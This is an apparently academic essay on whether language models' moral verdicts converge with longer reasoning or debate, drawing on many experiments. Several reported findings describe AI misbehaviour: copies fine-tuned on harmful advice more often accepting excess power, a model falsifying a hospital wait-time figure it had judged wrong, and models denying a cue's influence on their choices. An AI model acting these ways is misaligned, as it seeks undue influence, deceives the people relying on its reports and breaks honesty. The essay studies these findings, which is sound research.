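In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the ten dimensions of Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include power, tradition, self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). In their account, the values a model expresses depend jointly on its weights, the prompt and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. Some dimensions are flexible enough for an operator to shift with a prompt or chain-of-thought reasoning. Others are rigid and keep returning to the same position until someone retrains the model.

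Neither rigid nor flexible dimensions fit the shortfall view neatly. Reasoning alone won't close a gap between two models on a rigid dimension. It might close one on a flexible dimension, but if a prompt can push a model either way on that dimension, a shift after reasoning isn't good evidence that the new position follows from the model's values.

### The first 256 tokens

Testing whether disagreement keeps shrinking as reasoning grows requires several reasoning budgets and reasoners with different starting views. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used both, although its aim was to improve safety testing. Kaplan trained copies of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions. One copy saw only good advice, another saw subtly harmful answers to 75% of the questions, and a third saw only harmful answers. Outside medicine,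 the copies trained on harmful advice were also more willing to accept more resources, access or influence than a task required.

Kaplan then limited the copies' reasoning to 0, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, cutting it off at the limit. The table shows how often each copy declined the extra power, calculated from the differences Kaplan reports.

| Training data | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
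|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good advice | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| 75% harmful | 63.5% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| All harmful | 44.6% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Gap between first and last | 39.8 points | 20.4 points | 15.6 points | 16.9 points |

Here reasoners with different dispositions do converge. The gap between the two extreme copies halves within 256 tokens (a few sentences), and each copy makes at least three-quarters of its total change in that span. The curve then flattens, and raising the budget from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the gap.

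A further experiment makes it doubtful that the copies were working out implications at all. This weakens a possible defence of the shortfall view, that the easy implications come first and closing the rest of the gap would need far more thought. Kaplan replaced the copies' reasoning with 256 tokens of filler that contained no moral argument, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. Without any reasoning, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers declined extra power 23 points less often than the copy trained on good advice. The difference was 15 points with filler and 5 points with the copies' own reasoning, so filler accounted for nearly half of the reduction. This estimate is shaky, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear.

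Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the copies answer without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training regain influence. Finally, reasoning brings all the copies closer to 100%, where they have less room to differ.

The first two mean that the copies came to agree because they share an original. Suppose Jane and Eric were once the same person, have each picked up new habits since, and both act more like their old self whenever they pause. They would agree more after pausing, but their agreement would be no evidence of whether their old self was right.

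Kaplan also chose questions where no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is good. The results therefore show how reliably a model acts on a settled standard, and we can't assume the curve would look the same for euthanasia or the footbridge dilemma.

### Pressure that enters the reasoning

Eric might spend his extra hour of thought finding reasons to agree with whoever spoke to him last. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested something similar in nine models. After a model answered a question, they asked it again with a nudge, a remark, with no argument, that experts or most people favoured the other answer. The nudge was helpful if it pointed to the answer in the test's key and misleading if it pointed away from it.

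Asking for brief reasoning before the answer made GPT-4o, an older model, more likely to change its answers to moral questions when nudged. It switched away from an answer that matched the key after 34.1% of misleading nudges, compared with 13.1% without reasoning. Helpful nudges succeeded 31.3% of the time, up from 15.3%. The average over the nine models rose from about 37% to 51% for both kinds of nudge, though three models became less likely to switch after misleading ones.

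Kim and Flanigan read 500 samples of reasoning from cases where a misleading nudge changed a model's answer. In about 82% of the moral cases, the reasoning included the nudge in its argument and never reached the answer the model would have given without it. In factual cases, the reasoning more often reached the right answer, but the model then gave the wrong one.

The paper concludes that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, but its data don't quite support this. Before any nudge, the models' moral answers matched the answer key 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on questions with two options. If a model's answers have no connection with the key, a nudge towards the key and a nudge away from it both simply contradict the answer the model has given, so we would expect it to follow both equally often. The rise under reasoning is harder to explain away, because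 it doesn't depend on the key. Models that reasoned were more willing to drop a moral judgment because somebody else held a different one.

Reasoning affected other models differently. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues asked five families of models which of two groups of people to save from death, and added a cue in favour of one group. Turning reasoning on removed about 65% of the effect of cues that applied social pressure, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group. In a second test, about social stereotypes, it removed little or none of these cues' effect.

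Reasoning made examples more influential, by contrast. When prompts showed three earlier choices in which the smaller group was saved, reasoning made these examples more than three times as effective on both tests. This may be because the models looked for a reason behind the pattern. When the examples favoured right-handed people, for example, Grok noticed the pattern in its written reasoning and then looked for a hypothesis that would make right-handed people's lives worth more.

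This is a bigger problem for the shortfall view than simple conformity. Grok reasoned quite well if its task was to explain the examples. But it treated three arbitrary choices as evidence, and used the extra reasoning to justify them. If the examples had favoured left-handed people, it would presumably have argued just as well for the opposite principle. People may do this too when they reflect on the norms they grew up with.

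### Does the stated reasoning produce the verdict?

All of this assumes that the reasoning a model writes is connected to its answer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, 2026) collected over 600 responses to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. They had another model sort the justifications into the six stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. About half of human adults reason mostly at the fourth stage. The models gave justifications from the top two stages 86% of the time, regardless of model size, and telling them to reason step by step made no significant difference.

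Kasat and colleagues measured the association between models' justifications and their choices with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It was 0.61, so a model's stated reasons usually suited its choice. But GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B tended to appeal to universal principles while choosing what a follower of ordinary social rules would choose. The mismatch was smallest in two large models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

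A correlation of this kind can't show that the reasons drove the choice. A lawyer's arguments almost always match the client's interests because the lawyer chooses them to fit. Testing causation requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too, as Kaplan did by replacing the reasoning with filler. In that test, the content of the reasoning accounted for somewhat more than half of its effect.

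Models' reports about themselves are no more reliable. In Blandfort and colleagues' study, a cue sometimes made a model less likely to choose the group the cue favoured. DeepSeek, choosing between five young people and six old ones, normally saved the old. With a cue to save the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. When asked afterwards about such reversals, models usually identified the cue correctly, but in 78% of cases they denied that it had affected them.

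A language model's moral verdict seems to depend on whether it reasons before or after giving it, as we would expect if the reasoning produced the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It varied the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before or after the verdict. Verdicts under different structured instructions matched only 67.6% of the time. When the same model was given identical instructions again, its verdict changed in 4% to 13% of cases, so chance explains only part of the disagreement.

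Whoever designs the questionnaire therefore decides some of these verdicts. Rawls's rule for discarding uncertain judgments raised the same problem, because two defensible procedures led the same person to different values. Explaining first is arguably the better procedure, since a verdict given first can't benefit from the explanation. That would be a reason to prefer one set of answers, but it wouldn't explain why other harmless changes also affect verdicts. Retelling a story from a different point of view, with the conflict unchanged, reversed or altered 24.3% of verdicts.

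### From judgment to action

Reasoning also has an effect that can be mistaken for convergence. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small open models what someone in a tempting situation ought to do, and separately put the models in that situation.

In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office. Emergency patients have waited 38 minutes on average, but the hospital will get a bonus that pays for Dana's job if the reported figure is under 30. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct said Dana should enter the true figure when asked which option was right, but it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs when acting as Dana. Across scenarios chosen because they tempted this model, it chose the option it had judged wrong about one time in five.

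Reblitz-Richardson then had the models reason about the stakes before acting, and compared this with having them restate the situation at similar length. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong act by 8 percentage points more than restating did in OLMo-3, and by 35 points more in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In OLMo-3, one sentence naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect without any reasoning.

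This is a good example of a shortfall, because the model already had the answer and failed to use it. But it isn't a disagreement about values. If Jane and Eric both began to act on their considered views, Jane would stop buying eggs from caged hens, and Eric would feel less guilty about serving painlessly killed hens, but they would disagree with each other as much as before.

In a second set of scenarios, following a written approval rule allows an absent person to suffer a loss, and openly breaking the rule prevents it. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards obeying the rule. Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting the person who could approve an exception, though the effect was only about a seventh as large as before.

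Some thoughtful people would say that the rule must be followed in cases like this, and others that the harm matters more. Two of the three models' answers favored the rule, but we can't tell whether those models had weighed the harm and found it less important or had learned to look for an instruction and follow it.

### More tokens and more reflection

A model can write thousands of tokens without reflecting on its values. It might restate the question, list considerations on each side, or defend a verdict it would have given anyway.

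One way to tell is to read the reasoning for signs of revision. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people mark whether a model checked its conclusion against the facts or reconsidered its first leaning. They also marked whether this could have changed the outcome or merely added a hedge. The two readers agreed well, so the distinction is usable. But explicit deliberation made the models' verdicts only a little more stable. A passage that reads like reconsideration may also have little to do with the verdict, as was the case with the universal principles that some of Kasat and colleagues' models recited.

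It is safer to watch the verdicts as the budget grows. Let pₘ(b) be the share of runs in which model m, with a budget of b tokens, calls an act permissible. The two kinds of convergence then become

- intrapersonal: pₘ(b) approaches 0 or 1 as b grows;
- interpersonal: pₘ(b) approaches the same value for every model m.

Madur's models nearly met the first condition without any thinking, since they rarely contradicted themselves across three attempts. This isn't surprising, because three of the five ran on a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. They were far from meeting the second condition on the disputed scenarios, where different models gave different verdicts. Stable verdicts that differ between models fit both the shortfall view and the underdetermination view, and only the shape of the curve at large b could separate the two. Kaplan's largest budget was only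 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and Kaplan didn't ask about disputed cases.

Even if the curves converged, as they partly did for Kaplan, the reason would be unclear. If all the models learned from much the same text, they might be converging on its patterns. Kaplan suggests testing one part of this by including reasoning in the examples used to retrain the copies. If two copies still converged as their reasoning budgets grew, it couldn't be because the retraining had changed only the answers they give without reasoning.

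An experimenter could apply the same method to a disputed value by training one copy of a model on Jane's view of hens and another on Eric's, each with its supporting arguments. The experimenter would then let the copies reason at greater length, from a few sentences up to a whole book. If both copies returned to the original model's verdict, the most likely explanation would be that the effects of its earlier training had persisted. A more interesting result would be for copies of several original models that disagreed about hens to all reach the same verdict. If Jane's copies and Eric's still disagreed however long they reasoned, and neither could find a mistake in the other's reasoning, that would be the best experimental evidence so far for underdetermination.

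## Agreement among language models

Suppose the copies trained on Jane's view of hens and on Eric's reached the same verdict, and so did models from several companies. Their verdicts might not be independent. If ten newspapers take a story from the same news agency, we have only one report. Language models learn from much the same text, their developers give them similar feedback, and in some experiments they read one another's answers before agreeing. Whether their agreement supports the shortfall view depends on which of these influences produced it.

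### Who gives way

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested pairs of models on 1,000 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because they had divided human commenters most. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of which reasons at length before answering. Each model could blame the writer, clear the writer, blame everybody, blame nobody or ask for more information.

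In the parallel format, each model first answered without seeing the other's verdict. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and explanation, and both answered again, for up to four rounds. They were instructed to find the correct verdict and not to change their answer just to agree.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Expected by chance | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
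| Claude and GPT | 66% | 47% | 25% | 9% | Claude 28%, GPT 3% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53% | 36% | 39% | 12% | Claude 34%, Gemini 33% |
| GPT and Gemini | 54% | 45% | 29% | 17% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41% |

The chance column shows how often two models would agree if each kept its overall verdict frequencies but assigned its verdicts to posts at random. For GPT and Claude, this is 47% of posts. Chance agreement is this high partly because all three models cleared the writer more than half the time, and GPT did so about 80% of the time. So the immediate agreement is less impressive than it looks, especially between GPT and Gemini.

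The later agreement came largely from one model giving way to the other. GPT changed its first verdict in six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, while Gemini changed its own in 412. If better arguments caused these changes, GPT must have had the better argument in almost every debate where a verdict changed.

That is hard to believe given the results from the sequential format, where one model answers first and the other reads its answer before replying. When Claude answered first, GPT agreed immediately nearly 90% of the time. When GPT answered first, Claude agreed immediately only about 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. Of the three models, GPT was the most likely to go along with another model's answer in this format, though it was the least likely to change its own answer in the other format.

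Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured both tendencies with a statistical model. When GPT had given a verdict in the previous round, its odds of giving that verdict again were 8.3 times as high, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini. When GPT saw another model give a verdict earlier in the same round, its odds of choosing that verdict were 9.2 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 90%. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so other models' verdicts hardly affected Claude's.

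In debates among three models, GPT steered the verdicts on more than 70% of posts towards clearing the writer when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second, although the dilemmas were the same. This path dependence makes consensus weak evidence that the models discovered an answer.

The models' explanations also became more similar when the models reached agreement. Another model listed up to five values, such as honesty or personal autonomy, that each explanation appealed to. In debates that started with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two lists rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached consensus. One model may have persuaded the other, or it may have changed its verdict for some other reason and then adopted the other model's reasons to justify it.

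Even telling a model that it was in a debate could change its judgment. Gemini cleared the writer of about 27% of the posts when judging alone, but about 51% in the opening round of a debate, before it had read anything from its opponent. These opening verdicts matched its solo verdicts 54% of the time, about as often as they matched the other two models' verdicts.

Newer models can also change their positions easily. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models argue opposite sides of moral dilemmas and safety questions. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9% of the time. Geng and colleagues also had one model try to persuade another by different methods. GPT-5 changed its position 73% of the time when the persuader offered information and 64% of the time when it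 cited prominent people. The content of an argument may therefore matter somewhat, but citing prominent people worked nearly as well as offering information.

Grok 4 changed its position on 27% of political questions after reading long political texts, with no opponent arguing against it. If two models came to agree after reading the same texts, we would have to ask whether other texts would have led them both to a different position.

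### Copies in conversation

Identical copies of a model have no differences in training to overcome when they try to agree. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate moral dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each model rated the dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus.

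The groups were more willing than single copies to accept directly harming one person to save several, as in the footbridge case. The estimated odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups (a log-odds shift of 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone throws a switch. All six models shifted on direct harm, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

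Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such cases, and one study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. No single explanation fit the shift in all the models. Groups of Llama 3.3 copies, for example, also became more accepting of some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which is hard to attribute to more careful thinking about consequences.

Each copy also gave a private rating afterwards, having been told to assume that the others would not see it. Keshmirian and colleagues print one discussion in full, about a parent in an occupied country who must hand over one of two children for lethal medical experiments, or the enemy will take both. The two copies started with ratings of 2 and 3 for handing over one child. Each praised and restated the other's last message, and their ratings gradually rose until they settled on 6. In private, one gave 7 and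 the other 6.

Someone who had conformed only in public would have gone back to their old view in private, and neither copy did. But one discussion can't show how often this happens, and the private ratings weren't independent of the discussion, because each copy still had the whole transcript in its prompt. A better test would give a fresh copy the same arguments with the ratings removed. If it also moved from around 2 to around 6, the arguments alone would be enough to explain the change, but if it stayed near 2, the copies had probably been following each other's ratings.

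The direction of the shift also depends on how the models are paired. In a later conference poster, also titled *Many LLMs are More Utilitarian Than One*, the same team reports that pairs of copies of the same model became more utilitarian (a shift of 0.29), while pairs of different models became less so (−0.30). The team then told some copies to reason from duties and others to reason as utilitarians. A pair told to reason from duties moved towards utilitarian ratings, while a mixed pair moved away from them.

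A defender of the shortfall view could argue that this last result fits it, because both kinds of pair may have been moving toward the same middle position, one from below and the other from above. To check, we would have to compare where the pairs ended up, since we can't tell from the sizes of the shifts whether the pairs converged.

### Closer to the average person

Models might also agree without interacting. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put thousands of driverless-car dilemmas to 75 model configurations separately. For each configuration, Takemoto calculated nine numbers measuring how strongly its choices depended on features such as age, species and the number of people at risk. The distance D measures how far these nine numbers are from the averages for human visitors to the Moral Machine website.

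Larger models were closer to the human average. If S is the number of parameters in a model, then roughly

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Size explains half of the variation in log D.

Takemoto also estimated the effect of extended reasoning. Leaving out the adjustments for model family and release date, the result was

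log₁₀ D = constant − 0.12 log₁₀ S − 0.16 R + 0.057 R log₁₀ S,

where R is 1 for models that reason at length and 0 for the others. The −0.16 means that reasoning models were closer to the human average, and the 0.057 means that this advantage shrinks as models get larger. If S is in billions of parameters, reasoning reduces the distance by about 31% for a model with one billion parameters and 10% for one with 100 billion. The advantage disappears at about 640 billion.

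The distances also varied less among larger models. Takemoto suggests that larger models may be converging on a more universal moral profile that reflects the mixture of views in their training data, or that each may simply be becoming more consistent and predictable, without all of them approaching one set of values.

If one model is at distance D₁ from the human average and another is at distance D₂, they can be at most D₁ + D₂ apart. This limit shrinks as both models get closer to the average. Similar distances alone don't imply similar values, because two models could be equally far from the average in opposite directions.

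There is probably some real convergence, but the models are converging on what people already think, which is a problem for the shortfall view. We would expect this convergence from any system that gets better at learning from human writing as it grows, whether or not the average person is right. If most people who write about hens care little about them, a larger model may learn that attitude more accurately.

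### Where people divide

An average also hides how much people disagree. If 55% of people find an act acceptable and 45% don't, a model that always calls it acceptable agrees with the majority but never expresses the view of the other 45%.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 1,618 dilemmas adapted from the same Reddit forum. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The models came close to the human share when almost all the people agreed. When people split nearly evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points, often because they kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

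This isn't necessarily a fault. If you asked Jane about hens 30 times, she would give the same answer each time, and nobody would expect her to represent the whole population. The results from a panel of models are more telling. When Russo and colleagues combined ten models from six families, the average error fell only to 22 points, from 25 for the best single models. If the models had reached their views independently, we might expect a panel to capture more of the variety in human views.

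The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while the human top ten made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models may have identified the considerations that matter and dropped the rest. But a model could also favour autonomy because its developers rewarded answers that respect users' choices. If several companies did this, their models would agree without any of them having addressed the concerns of people who care about other values.

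Training models to reason may make them worse at predicting disagreement among people. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how human annotators would divide over whether a post was hate speech, what emotion it expressed, or which chatbot answer was more helpful. They compared reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary models built on the same base.

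On items that had split the annotators, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons, compared with 62% on a random selection that included many items people agreed about. Writing out their reasoning helped the ordinary models on divisive items, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues point to the reasoning models' training, which rewards them for finding a single correct answer.

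None of these tasks was a moral dilemma, and predicting other people's views is different from forming one's own. But if the habit carries over to moral questions, reasoning models may agree on them partly because training has taught the models to treat every question as if it had one answer. This could explain some of the small rise in agreement that Madur found when models had thinking switched on.

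### Settling by repetition

A model's answers can also stop changing without getting any closer to the truth. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models review and revise their own answers ten times. The 144 sequences of revisions covered arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. DeVilling measured how much the text changed in each round, on a scale where 0 means no change.

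The average change fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. On the arithmetic and coding tasks, where DeVilling could check accuracy, it stayed the same or fell slightly. The models had mostly been rewording their earlier answers, so the smaller changes were not evidence that they were approaching their best answers. In other sequences, a single outside check at the third round, such as a calculation, made the next change 28% larger than before.

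The study is small, its models are old, and edit distance measures wording better than ideas. Still, it shows why a verdict that stops changing as the reasoning budget grows might not be a reflective equilibrium in any interesting sense. Eric could reread his notes on painless killing every evening and change nothing, without ever having considered a serious objection. No calculation would check his conclusion either. The closest substitute is probably a new case or argument from someone who disagrees, such as Jane.

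### The same wrong answers

Questions with known answers let us see how often models agree for reasons other than being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases where two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The two chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a set of 349 models and 60% of the time in a set of 71, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and so did models with shared characteristics. Two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

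Models from different companies can share mistakes too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, each tended to repeat its wrong answer when asked again, so their consistency wasn't a reliable sign that they were right. They may also have favoured the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, but with so few questions the evidence is only suggestive.

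Some wrong answers are simply tempting. Many people say that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents, and they haven't copied one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Suppose that two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and that h is how often two wrong answers from other models match on the same question. If their errors were otherwise independent, then among the cases where at least one of the pair is wrong, we would expect them to share a wrong answer at a rate of

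p₁p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h.

If each model is wrong 40% of the time and h is one half, this rate is 12.5%. A higher rate would suggest that the two models share something beyond a tendency toward the same answers.

We could similarly test whether two models agree on moral verdicts more than we would predict from each verdict's general appeal. But this wouldn't explain why a verdict appeals to nearly every model. It may have the best reasons behind it, or it may be the most common opinion in the text they all learned from.

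### Training models apart

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary what the models initially learn. Kaplan's copies all came from one model, and even models from different companies would have been trained on many of the same books and websites.

Suppose the experimenter prepares two versions of a large body of text. They contain the same mathematics, science and facts about hens, but in one version people write about animals as Jane does, and in the other as Eric does. The experimenter trains several models from scratch on each version, then gives half of each group feedback from people who share Jane's outlook and the other half feedback from people who share Eric's, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the feedback. Some models should get no training on problems with a single correct answer, in case that training produces agreement by itself.

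The models would never see one another's answers. Each would judge the same disputed cases with larger and larger reasoning budgets, and the arguments it considered would come in a random order. Let A_same(b) be how often two models trained on the same version agree when the budget is b tokens, and A_diff(b) how often two models trained on different versions agree. The effect of the text is then

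G(b) = A_same(b) − A_diff(b).

If the shortfall view is right, G(b) should shrink towards zero and A_diff(b) should rise towards 1 as b grows. Both changes are needed, because G(b) would also shrink if all the models became equally erratic. If a large gap remained on the question of painless killing but vanished on the question of cramped cages, the underdetermination view would look right about the first question and the shortfall view about the second.

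Two other kinds of question would show whether the experiment was working. Models from both sets should come to agree on difficult arithmetic, and if they didn't, their reasoning would be too poor for us to learn anything about ethics from it. They should not come to agree on a pure convention. Suppose everyone drives on the left in one version of the text and on the right in the other. If all the models concluded after long reasoning that the left was the correct side, something other than good reasons would be making them agree, and it might also be making them agree about hens.

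Even these models would have learned from people, who feel pain, raise children and depend on one another. Agreement among the models might therefore come from values that nearly all people share. Such agreement would still support the shortfall view, because that view is about actual people such as Jane and Eric rather than every possible reasoner.
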